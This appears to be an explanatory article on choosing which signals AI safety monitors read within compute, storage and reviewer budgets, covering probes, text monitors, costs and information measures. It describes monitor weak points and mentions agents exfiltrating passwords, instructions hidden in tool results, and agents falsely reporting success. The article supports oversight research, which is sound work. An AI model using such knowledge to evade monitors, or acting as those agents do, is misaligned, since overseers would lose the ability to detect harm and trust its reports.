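# Choosing Which Signals to Monitor in an AI System on a Limited Budget

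## What an AI monitor can observe, and why it must choose

Monitoring an AI system means watching it in use to catch behavior that its developer or operator does not want. The system is usually a large language model, a neural network that reads and writes text. Increasingly, the model works as an agent, calling tools such as a web browser or a command line and reading the results in a loop until the task ends. Each run leaves more evidence than anyone can store or read, so the operator must choose which parts to observe. Engineers face a similar choice when placing twenty thermometers in a large building, as do statisticians who can pay for only some of the measurements they want. Their answers make up the theories of sensor selection and optimal experimental design, along with the mathematics of submodular functions, which describes diminishing returns.

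### What one task leaves behind

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to diagnose and fix a company's failing nightly backup. The agent's language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or word fragments. It passes every token through a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model, and at each layer it computes a vector of several thousand numbers, called activations. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, write $h_t^\ell$ for the activations of token $t$ as they enter layer $\ell$. A complete record of the activations would contain hundreds of thousands of numbers per token.

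Before acting, the model typically writes out its reasoning, such as "The log file should show the error, so I'll open that first." It then outputs either text for the user or a tool call, in this case a command that prints the log. The tool runs, its result is added to the conversation as more tokens with their own activations, and the loop starts again. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes each message as a triple of sender, receiver and content, $m_t = (s_t, r_t, c_t)$, and calls the ordered messages up to turn $t$ the trace, $\tau_t = (m_1, \dots, m_t)$.

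The computer that runs the agent's tools can keep its own system logs. These can record when the agent's command opens a network connection or changes a file, even if the agent does not mention it in the conversation.

A signal is any one of these streams: the activations of a single layer, the written reasoning, the tool calls, or the network log. A signal's usefulness can change from one model to the next, so a good choice of signals for this year's model may be a poor one for its successor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning, and how far they can control what their reasoning contains. Base models that predict text better also reason better without writing anything down, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) can increase models' control over their written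 reasoning. The paper acknowledges that both measures are imperfect stand-ins for how much a monitor can learn from written reasoning, but it predicts that this reasoning will become harder to monitor as models grow more capable.

### Monitors, recall and false alarms

A monitor is a program or person that reads signals and scores how likely misbehaviour is. Misbehaviour includes both a user's misuse of the model and the model's own unwanted actions. Pramod and colleagues specify a monitor by its view (the parts of the trace it reads), its cadence (the messages at which it produces a score) and its scoring function. When the score reaches a chosen threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. Choosing signals means choosing the view, although Pramod and colleagues limit the view to the trace, which excludes activations.

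Many monitors are themselves language models that read the text. The main alternative is a probe, a small classifier that a developer trains on activations from labelled examples. The simplest kind, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, set it out, multiplies each token's activation vector $x_j$ by a learned weight vector $w$ and averages over the $n$ tokens:

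$$p = \sigma\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j + b\Big),$$

where $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a score between 0 and 1. A probe is cheap because the model has already computed the activations in the course of its ordinary work.

Building any probe already involves a small choice about which signals to read. Kramár and colleagues use one layer from the middle of the model. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They chose it by cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest. Alfano and colleagues, at the developer Reflection AI, built a probe that can read several layers but ignores the rest.

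A monitor's recall is the share of misbehaviour it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases on which it raises an alarm. Lowering the alarm threshold raises both, so a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate. McKenzie and colleagues looked for conversations in which significant harm was at stake. At a false-positive rate of 1%, their best probe caught 43% of them and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. When Alfano and colleagues looked for misuse in cybersecurity, the probe did better. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation traces, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a text monitor running on the model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. The two experiments differ in target, models, data and permitted false alarms, so they don't show whether monitoring activations is generally better than monitoring text.

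Because misbehaviour is rare, even a 1% false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones. If a hundred of a million conversations are harmful, a monitor with 43% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would raise 43 true alarms and roughly 10,000 false ones. McKenzie and colleagues therefore judged that neither their probes nor most of the language-model monitors could be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

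### The problem stated formally

Let $V$ be the set of candidate signals. Each signal $s$ has a cost $c(s)$, the operator has a budget $B$, and a function $f$ assigns a value $f(S)$ to every set of signals $S$ that the operator might observe. The task is

$$\max_{S \subseteq V} f(S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s \in S} c(s) \le B.$$

The operator's task is to find the most valuable set of signals $S$ that fits within the budget. A natural measure of that value, $f(S)$, is the recall of the best available monitor that reads only the signals in $S$, at a false-positive rate the operator has fixed in advance.

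The notation comes from work on physical sensors. *Multi-type Sensor Placement for PDE-based Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) assigns each sensor a cost based on its type. *Multifidelity sensor placement in Bayesian state estimation problems* (2026) treats choosing a mix of cheap and expensive sensors under one budget as a variant of the knapsack problem, where the goal is to fill a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable load.

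Choosing signals is difficult largely because their values do not simply add up, unlike the values of items in the textbook knapsack problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the budget is 10 units and each of three signals uses 5. Layer 40 alone gives a recall of 60%, layer 41 alone 58%, and the network log alone 40%. An operator who ranks the signals one by one picks the two layers. But neighbouring layers may carry nearly the same information, so that together they reach only 62%, while layer 40 and the network log reach 78%. The operator therefore has to evaluate sets of signals, and with 80 layers and six other streams, there are about 35 million ways to pick just five.

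So far the operator picks one set and applies it to every case. In the adaptive version a policy takes the place of the set. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that names a first signal to observe, looks at the result, and then either names another signal or stops. Write $\phi$ for everything that the signals would show in a particular case, which the operator does not know in advance, and $S(\pi,\phi)$ for the signals that the policy ends up observing in that case. The task becomes

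$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[f(S(\pi,\phi),\phi)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s \in S(\pi,\phi)} c(s) \le B \ \text{ for every } \phi.$$

Here $f(S,\phi)$ is the value of observing $S$ in case $\phi$, $\mathbb{E}_\phi$ is an average over cases, and the earlier $f(S)$ is the same average when $S$ is fixed across cases. An operator might prefer to cap only the average resources used per case, so that what is saved on easy cases can go toward examining a few hard ones at length. Cascades do this by having a monitor that uses few resources screen every case and pass selected ones to a monitor that uses more.

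Monitoring a fixed set of signals is itself a policy, one whose choices don't depend on the results. The best policy therefore does at least as well as the best fixed set at the same budget. But a policy tuned on bad estimates can easily do worse than a fixed set.

### Three budgets and two uses

The single letter $B$ stands for three scarce things: compute, storage and the time of human reviewers.

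Compute is the budget that developers discuss most. Kramár and colleagues point out that checking every interaction with a second model of comparable ability could double the cost of running the system. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their probes use about a millionth of the compute of the language-model monitors they compared. In the test by Alfano and colleagues, with 64 simultaneous users, the probe cut the model's output speed by 0.6%, though it needed an additional graphics processor. Simple rules use even less compute. A monitor in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) checks for repeated tool errors and for numbers in the answer that no tool returned, and it takes about 7 millionths of a second per trace. It targets wrong answers, not misbehaviour, and its results show the risk of choosing a monitor because it uses little compute. Withholding a third of GPT-4o-mini's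 answers lowered the share of tasks that ended in a wrong answer from 55.8% to 32.8%, but withholding the same number at random would have lowered it to 37.1%.

Storage matters because activations take up much more room than text. An operator can partly avoid this problem by keeping the text and recomputing the activations later. *Doomed from the Start* (2026), a study of stopping failing agent runs early, did this by feeding the recorded tokens back through the model. This saves storage but takes more compute, and it works only while the operator still has both the text and the model's weights. Network activity that was never logged can't be recovered this way, so, other things equal, an operator has reason to use storage first for signals that can't be recomputed.

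Unlike compute and storage, review time is spent on alarms rather than on signals. An extra signal may even save reviewers time if it helps rule out false alarms. Review time is therefore easier to include in $f$ than in $c(s)$, and Pramod and colleagues do roughly this when they maximise detection under a 10% cap on the false-positive rate. With that cap, an operator with 100,000 harmless traces a day would get up to 10,000 false alarms a day. A team able to read only 200 traces a day would need a cap of 0.2%. If compute and storage are both tight, the formal problem needs a separate $c(s)$ and a separate limit for each, unless the operator can convert them into money.

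The value of a signal also depends on the monitor's purpose. Some monitors are meant to block an action while the task is still running, and others to help people investigate afterwards. In one of the traces that Pramod and colleagues built, an agent drafts an email meant to steal passwords at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and sends the stolen data out at message 68. An alarm at message 25 leaves plenty of time to intervene, but an alarm at message 71 can only help investigators. Pramod and colleagues give a monitor credit only if its first alarm falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the step that completes the harm. The median length of that window is 10 messages in their traces of misuse spread over several requests, and 2 messages in traces where the malicious instruction arrived inside a tool result.

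A network log that arrives once an hour would be nearly useless for real-time blocking, but it might be the best evidence an investigator has the next day. Probes suit blocking because they can score each token as the model processes it. When Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on their model, they estimated that the probe would cut the share of successful attacks from 8.27% to 0.56%. This estimate counts an attack as blocked if the probe flags it by the end of the response, and attackers in a replay cannot react to the probe.

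### Present practice

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most capable models at the time, was monitoring 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents. The monitor received everything the agent had seen and done, including its tool calls and written reasoning. More severe cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes. The remaining traffic came mainly from bespoke or local set-ups that the monitor did not yet reach, so the gap was technical rather than financial. A company can probably afford this coverage more easily for its own staff's agents than for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

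Even there, layered monitoring has replaced reading everything with the strongest model. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists activation probes as the bottom layer, with a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and human responders above them. Google DeepMind has used work by Kramár and colleagues to deploy probes against misuse in public versions of Gemini.

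Developers already choose among signals, but as of early December 2026 there appears to be no published monitor whose designers used submodular or optimal-design methods to choose signals from across activations, outputs and logs. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compares statistical methods for raising alarms in real time. It notes that the quality of a monitor's signal limits how well the monitor can perform, and it leaves to future work how to combine signals and how to find the best trade-off between accuracy and cost.

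The nearest precedent is *AgentSoV* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a system for diagnosing faults in a team of cooperating agents. It models the team as a production line, where an error at one station travels to the next. The run is grouped into stages, each with a state, a vector that carries variation along the line. In the linear model, the state at one stage is the sum of what the previous stage passes on, the effect of the information supplied to the current stage, the effect of any fault that enters there, and random noise. The supplied information can be observed directly, but the state is generally hidden and can be observed only through a noisy measurement constructed from the stage's output. Given a monitoring budget, the method selects a small set of these measurements that can reveal the possible faults and distinguish between them. This is signal selection in the full sense,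 but the candidates are all stage outputs, not activations, and the purpose is to find where a failure began rather than to detect misbehaviour.

The guarantees for AI monitors are carried over from the literature on sensors and experiments and have not yet been tested. Work on a related problem suggests applying them with care. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) used sensor-placement methods to choose a few benchmarks to run on a new language model, so that their scores could predict its scores on the rest. The usual information measures, entropy and mutual information, led to worse selections than an objective that directly rewarded predicting every benchmark. Entropy favoured benchmarks that the chosen ones predicted poorly, and mutual information favoured those that the others predicted well, but neither measure was based on how well a benchmark predicts the others.

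## Listing the candidate signals and pricing them

The formal problem takes the set of candidates $V$ and their costs $c(s)$ as given, but an operator has to list the candidates and estimate their costs. "The tool calls" is too vague to assign a cost to, because a monitor that reads each call by itself reads far less text than one that rereads the whole trace before every call. A candidate therefore consists of a signal, a view (how much of the signal the monitor reads), and a cadence (how often the monitor produces a score).

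### From streams to candidates

For the agent repairing the nightly backup, the narrowest candidate text monitor reads only the agent's latest message, and the widest reads everything so far. Pramod and colleagues tested both, along with monitors that read what the user and the tools sent but never the agent's own replies. They also tested a monitor that makes two calls for each agent message, one to copy passages out of the trace and one to score them. The scoring call has less to read, but the copying call still has to read the whole trace, so the design saves little reading.

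For activations, the view is a choice of layers and token positions. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) monitored an agent running on the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B. The main probe read a single layer at the last token of the request that followed a tool result, and a secondary version averaged that layer over the whole request. An operator of a 48-layer model could read each layer at the last token of a message, as an average over the message, or at every token, which already makes 144 candidates.

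Some entries can be removed immediately. Someone who reaches a model only through a provider's interface normally can't capture activations. A monitor that reads the trace only once, at the end, can't block anything, because it can raise an alarm only when it produces a score. Narrow views should stay on the list even when a wider view contains them, because Pramod and colleagues cite evidence that monitors often do better with less to read.

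Checking more often also takes up review time because it produces more false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags a harmless message with probability $p$, and its errors at $n$ checks are independent, it wrongly flags the task with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. Gao calculates that for $p = 5\%$, this probability is 40% with ten checks and 64% with twenty. Errors within one task are rarely independent, and without independence the probability can be anywhere from $p$ to $np$ (or to 1, if $np$ exceeds 1). The operator should therefore set the threshold based on false alarms per task, which usually means a stricter threshold for a monitor that checks more often.

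### What a language-model monitor costs

Pramod and colleagues price a language-model monitor by the tokens it reads and the tokens it writes. For a monitor $M$ on a trace $\tau$,

$$\text{Cost}(M,\tau) = \kappa_{\text{in}} \sum_{t \in C_M(\tau)} \ell\big(V_M(\tau_t)\big) + \kappa_{\text{out}}\, N_s \sum_{t \in C_M(\tau)} \ell(o_t).$$

Here $C_M(\tau)$ is the set of messages at which the monitor gives a score. $V_M(\tau_t)$ is the part of the trace it reads at message $t$ ($V$ alone is the set of candidates), and $o_t$ is the short explanation and score it writes. The function $\ell$ counts tokens, and $\kappa_{\text{in}}$ and $\kappa_{\text{out}}$ are the prices of a token read and a token written. $N_s$ is the number of answers the monitor averages into each score. Pramod and colleagues averaged five answers from most of the models they ran themselves and took one from those they reached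 through a provider.

Suppose a trace has 60 messages of 200 tokens each, and the monitor scores either all of them or every third one, where the agent announces its next step. Each answer is 50 tokens long, the monitor averages five answers, and a written token costs five times as much as a read one. With these invented numbers, the formula gives:

| View | Cadence | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost, in read tokens |
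|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest agent message | Every third message | 4,000 | 5,000 | 29,000 |
| Whole trace so far | Every third message | 126,000 | 5,000 | 151,000 |
| Whole trace so far | Every message | 366,000 | 15,000 | 441,000 |
| Whole trace | Once, at the end | 12,000 | 250 | 13,250 |

When a monitor rereads the trace at every message, the amount it reads grows roughly with the square of the number of messages. Doubling the trace to 120 messages would raise the total from 366,000 tokens to about 1.45 million. For the monitor that reads only the latest agent message, most of the cost comes from writing its answers. Pramod and colleagues estimate that step-by-step reasoning makes answers ten to a hundred times longer. At ten times, that monitor would cost 254,000, and one that reads the whole trace equally often would cost 376,000. Reading the whole trace would then cost about 1.5 times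 as much as reading the latest message, down from five times.

The formula doesn't count the instructions that the monitor rereads for every score. It also doesn't allow for caching, where the computer keeps its work on earlier text and processes only what is new. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One version checks a response repeatedly as the model writes it, each time in the context of the whole conversation, and the paper reports that caching makes this practical. Caching works only if the text the monitor reads each time begins with the text it read the time before. With perfect caching, the two monitors that reread the trace would each process about 12,000 tokens of it, instead of 126,000 and 366,000.

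Prices per token differ by roughly a factor of ten between small and large models, so the list should also record which model reads each signal. A small model may be good value for one kind of misbehaviour and poor value for another. Pramod and colleagues tested models of different sizes as a monitor that reads the whole trace and judges the agent's latest action. For malicious instructions hidden in tool results, the monitor's chance of ranking a harmful trace above a harmless one fell from 98% with a 27-billion-parameter model to 81% with a 2-billion-parameter model. For misuse spread over several requests, it fell only from 95% to 90%.

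The price also has to reflect how the monitor actually runs. When Pramod and colleagues used Qwen3.6 27B with its default settings, it reasoned at the start of every answer and reached the output limit before giving a score. One monitor's output rose from 3,900 tokens per trace to 13,900, and its scores were no better than chance. With the reasoning turned off, the same monitor ranked a harmful trace above a harmless one 96.7% of the time. The fault was visible without labelled examples because the number of distinct scores had fallen from 303 to 10.

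### What activations cost to read and to move

A linear probe needs two operations per activation, a multiplication and an addition. Cunningham and colleagues work out the total for a probe that reads all 46 layers of a model with a width of 4,096, meaning that each layer computes 4,096 numbers per token:

$$2 \times 46 \times 4{,}096 \approx 377{,}000 \text{ operations per token}.$$

A linear probe on a single layer needs about 8,000 operations per token. A separate language model needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so even a small one with 4 billion parameters uses about 8 billion, roughly a million times as many as the probe.

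More elaborate probes can also need little compute. An attention probe takes a weighted average over the tokens, with more weight on those that look relevant. Kramár and colleagues show that the probe can update its previous result when a new token arrives, rather than recompute the average over the whole conversation, so its total compute grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

The operator also has to capture the activations. Gao measured the delay and memory this adds for one layer of the 7-billion-parameter model. Capturing the layer added no measurable delay when the model handled one sequence at a time, and 0.067% when it handled eight together. The captured activations took up between 4 and 41 MiB, depending on the length of the text. These figures don't include running the probe.

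Moving those megabytes often takes longer than the arithmetic. A linear probe does two operations on each 2-byte number, or one per byte, while a modern AI chip can do hundreds of operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its own memory. The probe therefore spends most of its running time waiting for data. The wait is much longer if the activations have already been moved off the chip to the host computer's memory or a disk. A probe that reads activations as the model produces them avoids that transfer.

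Training a probe often requires storing activations. Kramár and colleagues trained one probe on prompts of up to a million tokens. At a width of 4,096 and 2 bytes per number, one prompt of that length would produce 8.2 GB of activations from a single layer. The full set didn't fit in the memory of Google's AI chips, so the team had to swap data between the chips and their host machines, and training cost 22 times as much as it did on short prompts. The team avoided most of this expense by designing probes that train on short prompts and still work on long ones. One of these had a weighted test error of 2.53%, compared with 2.38% for the probe trained on long prompts. The 22-fold increase applies only to building the probe, so an operator should spread that cost over the period in which the probe will be in use.

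### Storing activations or recomputing them

An operator who wants to examine activations later must either store them or recompute them. In a model with 48 layers, a width of 4,096 and 2 bytes per number, each layer produces $4{,}096 \times 2 = 8{,}192$ bytes per token, or 8.2 kB. If the model handles a billion tokens a day, a day's activations fill about 8.2 TB for one layer and 393 TB for all 48. Storing all of them would require writing 4.6 GB every second.

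At 4 bytes per token, the same day's text takes up only 4 GB. Tool and network logs add to this by an amount that depends on the agent framework. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for verifying what a data centre has computed, uses a deliberately pessimistic 200 bytes per token, because some services wrap each token in its own set of labels. Even at that rate, the text takes up 200 GB a day, about a fortieth of the space needed for one layer's activations.

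A 28 TB hard disk cost an estimated €500 in early 2026. At that price, the disk space for 30 days of data would cost about €2 for plain text, €4,400 for one layer's activations, and €211,000 for the activations of all 48 layers. These figures exclude backup copies and the machines that hold the disks.

Keeping only the last token of each 200-token message would cut storage to 41 GB a day for one layer and about 2 TB a day for all 48. An operator could also keep just a probe's score for each token, which takes a few bytes, but investigators could not then run a different probe on the same record.

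The alternative is to recompute the activations from saved text, which works because a model with fixed weights turns the same input into the same activations, apart from rounding. Gao states the consequence formally. Let $O$ be everything the model read, $A$ the activations and $Y$ the behaviour that the monitor should predict. Then

$$I(Y; A \mid O) = 0,$$

which means that $A$ contains no information about $Y$ beyond what is already in $O$. A probe may still catch what a text monitor misses, since no real monitor extracts everything from the text. But an operator who deletes the activations loses nothing for good, provided that the record of $O$ is complete. It has to include the operator's standing instructions to the model, the tool results and every token that the model wrote. Having the written tokens also saves time, because the model can process them all in one pass instead of generating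 them again one by one.

A standard model with the dimensions in the example has about 10 billion parameters, so recomputing takes about 20 billion operations per token, plus an amount that grows with the length of the text. Ignoring that extra amount, a chip that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would need about 14 hours for the whole day's billion tokens and about 8 minutes for 1% of them. Recomputing costs far less than storing every layer if investigators examine only a small share of traces. The savings are smaller when they want a single moment late in a long trace, because the model has to process everything before it.

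Developers who train probes disagree about whether to store activations. Cunningham and colleagues, whose probes read every layer, found that moving activations into ordinary memory or storage took far more resources than recomputing them. Kramár and colleagues, whose probes read one layer, recommend saving activations to disk and attribute the disagreement to the number of layers. Reuse probably matters too. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their main probe designs from 100 random starting points and automatically searched through about 2,500 designs, so they could use saved activations many times. Saving activations also let them train probes on a small set of chips instead of the much larger installation that a production Gemini model needs.

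When a developer updates the model, the operator has to keep the old weights for as long as anyone might want to examine that version's traces, though 10 billion parameters at 2 bytes each take up only 20 GB. Recomputing also requires doing the arithmetic in nearly the same way. Computers round intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and the order can depend on how many requests the chip is processing together. Cankaya and colleagues report that many systems already reproduce their results bit for bit when the hardware, low-level software and number of requests per batch stay the same. They recommend that the operator log these conditions to allow exact replay.

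A monitor rarely needs that much precision, since a change in the last digits should barely move a probe's score. Such a change can matter when a trace scored very close to the alarm threshold, so an operator who may later have to explain why an alarm did or didn't go off should keep the original score.

### Costs that candidates share

The operator pays to capture a layer once, however many probes then read it. Cunningham and colleagues take advantage of this when they test several probe designs at the same time on freshly computed activations. Adding up the stand-alone prices of the probes would count the capture again for each one. A more accurate cost function separates what candidates share from what each one adds:

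$$c(S) = \sum_{r \in R(S)} a_r + \sum_{s \in S} b_s.$$

$R(S)$ is the set of resources that the candidates in $S$ need, such as a captured layer or a stored copy of the trace. Each resource $r$ has a one-time cost $a_r$, and each candidate $s$ adds its own cost $b_s$. Suppose that capturing a layer costs 10 units and each probe on it costs 1. One probe then costs 11 units in total, and five cost 15 because they share the captured layer. An operator with 15 units who budgets 11 for every probe will stop at one, even though the budget covers five.

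Language-model monitors can share costs in a similar way. The formula from Pramod and colleagues multiplies only the cost of writing by $N_s$, because the monitor can give five answers after reading the trace once. A monitor that has read a trace for signs of data theft could also answer a question about sabotage by writing a few more tokens, though the operator would have to check that it still answers both questions well.

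Recomputing layer 20 requires computing layers 1 to 19, so including those earlier layers takes almost no extra compute. The model can then stop without computing the other 28. Each layer stored on disk adds 8.2 TB a day. An operator who is short of compute can therefore budget for the first 20 layers as one item, but one who is short of disk space has to budget for each layer separately.

When costs overlap like this, a candidate's price depends on what else the operator has chosen, so the budget constraint $\sum_{s \in S} c(s) \le B$ no longer applies. If each probe reads only one layer, the operator can restore fixed prices by listing bundles, such as "layer 20 with one probe" and "layer 20 with three probes", and choosing at most one per layer. The list gets longer, but the prices of the chosen bundles add up to the correct total.

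## Measuring what a set of signals is worth

Besides the cost of each set of signals $S$, the operator needs a measure of its value, $f(S)$. There are at least four reasonable ways to define $f$, and the choice can change which set is best. Let $Y=1$ for a case of misbehaviour and $Y=0$ for a harmless case, and let $X_S$ be everything the signals in $S$ show about that case.

### Four definitions of value

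Engineers who choose among physical sensors often use mutual information. Williams, Fisher and Willsky, in *Performance Guarantees for Information Theoretic Sensor Resource Management* (2007), define it as the expected fall in uncertainty about an unknown quantity:

$$f_{\text{info}}(S) = I(Y;X_S) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X_S).$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a case with a 1-in-10,000 chance of misbehaviour has about 0.0015 bits. Mutual information measures how much an observer with unlimited computing power would learn about $Y$ from $S$.

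This limits what a monitor can achieve, but a real monitor may fall short of the limit. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) prove in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* that reading a model's written reasoning as well as its prompt can raise the best possible accuracy by at most $\sqrt{2I}$, where $I$ is the extra information in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). They also calculate that a monitor answering a yes-or-no question that starts at even odds needs at least 0.119 bits for 70% accuracy, 0.531 for 90% and 0.919 for 99%. Going from 90% to 99% therefore takes over three times as many bits as going from 50% to 70%.

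An operator who can put a price on mistakes can use the expected loss avoided:

$$f_{\text{loss}}(S) = \min_m \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Y, m(\varnothing))\big] - \min_m \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Y, m(X_S))\big].$$

Here $m$ is a monitor, $\ell$ is the loss from its mistakes, and $m(\varnothing)$ is a monitor that observes nothing. This measures how much harm and wasted work the signals would prevent. Gao gives a version for alarms, $bR_1 - cR_0 - C$, where $R_1$ is the share of unsafe cases caught, $R_0$ is the share of safe cases that raise an alarm, and $C$ is the cost of monitoring. Since $R_1$ and $R_0$ are rates, the weights $b$ and $c$ must account for how common each type of case is.

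Weighted coverage answers which kinds of misbehaviour would go unobserved:

$$f_{\text{cov}}(S) = \sum_k w_k\, \mathbf{1}\big[\text{some signal in } S \text{ reveals kind } k\big].$$

The weight $w_k$ can reflect how harmful a kind of incident is, even if it is rare. Suppose that 90 of 100 past incidents were data theft and 10 were tampering with logs. A set that catches 90% of the thefts and no tampering has a recall of 81%. A set that catches 80% of the thefts and 60% of the tampering has a recall of 78%, but it covers both kinds. Coverage ignores false alarms, so the operator has to limit those separately.

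Recall at a fixed false-positive rate $\alpha$, the measure used so far, builds that limit in:

$$f_\alpha(S) = \max_{m,\,t}\ \Pr\big(m(X_S) > t \mid Y=1\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr\big(m(X_S) > t \mid Y=0\big) \le \alpha,$$

where $t$ is the alarm threshold. It answers how much misbehaviour the operator will catch with the false alarms it can afford. A close relative fixes the share of all cases flagged, which matches the capacity of a review team directly. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses it to compare detectors of agents that wrongly report success. With 10% of traces flagged, a classifier built on word frequencies found 72% of the false successes and the strongest language-model judge found 13%. Half of the classifier's flags were still false alarms.

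*A Semidefinite Programming Based Search Strategy for Feature Selection* (Naghibi, Hoffmann and Pfister, 2014) gives a small example in which the better signal depends on which of these definitions is used. Applied to monitoring, the example has misbehaviour in half of the cases. A quiet signal fires on 50% of the misbehaviour and never on a harmless case, while a sensitive signal fires on 70% of the misbehaviour and 10% of the harmless cases. The quiet signal has slightly more mutual information, about 0.31 bits against just under 0.30, but the sensitive signal leads to fewer mistakes, 20% against 25%. The sensitive signal also has higher recall if the operator can accept a false-positive rate of 10%. If the limit is 5%, the operator would have to ignore half of the sensitive signal's alarms at random, which would cut its recall to 35%, below the quiet signal's 50%.

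The ranking can also depend on how rare misbehaviour is. In another example from Naghibi and colleagues, 10% of cases are misbehaviour, and the sensitive signal now fires on all of it and on 20% of harmless cases. The quiet signal is wrong in 5% of cases and the sensitive one in 18%, but the sensitive one has about 0.02 bits more mutual information. Naghibi and colleagues count this in favour of mutual information, because a plain error rate neglects the rare class. But if only one case in 1,000 is misbehaviour, the quiet signal has more mutual information, 0.0052 bits against 0.0023. When one case in ten is misbehaviour, the sensitive signal has the lower expected loss if a miss is more than 3.6 times as bad as a false alarm. At one in 1,000, a miss has to be more than about 400 times as bad.

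Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is useful because it doesn't depend on how common misbehaviour is, which operators rarely know. But it is harder to optimise than weighted coverage, because it may lack the diminishing returns that weighted coverage always has.

### The information ceiling

Mutual information has a more basic problem when some of the signals are activations. As noted for storage, activations $A$ add no information to a complete record $O$ of the text. A model with fixed weights computes them from it, so $A = g(O)$ for some function $g$, and knowing $O$ already settles $A$:

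$$I(Y;A\mid O) = H(Y\mid O) - H(Y\mid O, A) = 0.$$

Gao argues that any rule $h(A)$ that reads activations is also a rule $h(g(O))$ that reads text, so with unlimited computing power the best text monitor is at least as good as the best probe. An operator who already records all the text and uses $f_{\text{info}}$ would therefore value every layer at zero.

Mutual information can't help choose between layers either. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations in a standard language model. They found no exceptions in billions of tests on six models. The activations of any one layer, taken over the whole prompt, therefore identify the prompt. This means every layer holds the same information in Shannon's sense, and an operator who has one layer gains no more of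 it from another. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that this means little in practice, because a unique serial number for each sentence would have as much mutual information with the sentence's properties as a language model's representation of the sentence.

The ceiling applies only to signals that the model computes from $O$. A network log can add information to a complete transcript because it records events outside the conversation. Activations can also add information if the saved text is incomplete. For activations that the prompt and written reasoning don't determine, Anwar and colleagues bound the gain in accuracy by $\sqrt{2I}$, where $I$ is the information those activations add. In a standard model with fixed weights, the prompt and reasoning determine all activations up to that point, so the bound is zero.

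The ceiling also assumes that the observer knows the model's weights. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) asked whether a hint in the prompt had caused a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. The transcript isn't enough to tell, but a linear probe detected evidence of the hint's effect in the activations. Someone with the weights could find out by running the model again without the hint, which is how Denamganaï determined whether the hint had caused the answer.

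### Usable information

Real monitors have limited computing power and limited training data. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the limit into the definition. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of monitors that the operator could run, each of which gives a probability for $Y$. The uncertainty that remains after observing $S$, and the usable information in $S$, are

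$$H_{\mathcal{M}}(Y\mid X_S) = \min_{m\in\mathcal{M}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log m(Y\mid X_S)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal{M}}(X_S \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{M}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{M}}(Y\mid X_S).$$

The penalty $-\log m(Y\mid X_S)$ grows as the monitor gives a lower probability to what actually happened. Usable information is therefore how much the signals reduce expected logarithmic loss. If $\mathcal{M}$ contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

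Computation can create usable information, even though it can't create mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted coded messages. In Shannon's sense, the encrypted messages contain as much information about the sender's plans as the decrypted ones, but a reader without the key can't use any of it. A language model may do something similar to decryption when it processes text, turning information spread over thousands of words into a form that a weighted sum of activations can pick out. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) shows that processing can also increase what a learner extracts from a limited number of examples.

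This helps explain why the probe from Alfano and colleagues caught more cyber misuse than a text monitor. The probe was trained on labels from language models that read the same text and answered a long series of questions about each passage. The evidence was in the text, but the text monitor had to find it in a single call, whereas the probe had learned from the results of the longer procedure.

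Processing can also make information harder to use. Denamganaï studied natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into a short English explanation. Monitors had to pick the true account of a conversation from several similar false ones. A score of 0% meant doing no better than with shuffled evidence, and 100% meant a perfect ranking. A language-model monitor scored 92% to 100% when it read the transcript, but 12% for one model and about 25% for another when it read the explanations.

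For choosing signals, the operator needs to know what a signal adds to those already in the set. Hewitt and colleagues estimate this by training one probe on the existing information and another on the existing information plus the new signal:

$$I_{\mathcal{M}}(X_s \to Y \mid X_S) = H_{\mathcal{M}}(Y\mid X_S) - H_{\mathcal{M}}(Y\mid X_S, X_s).$$

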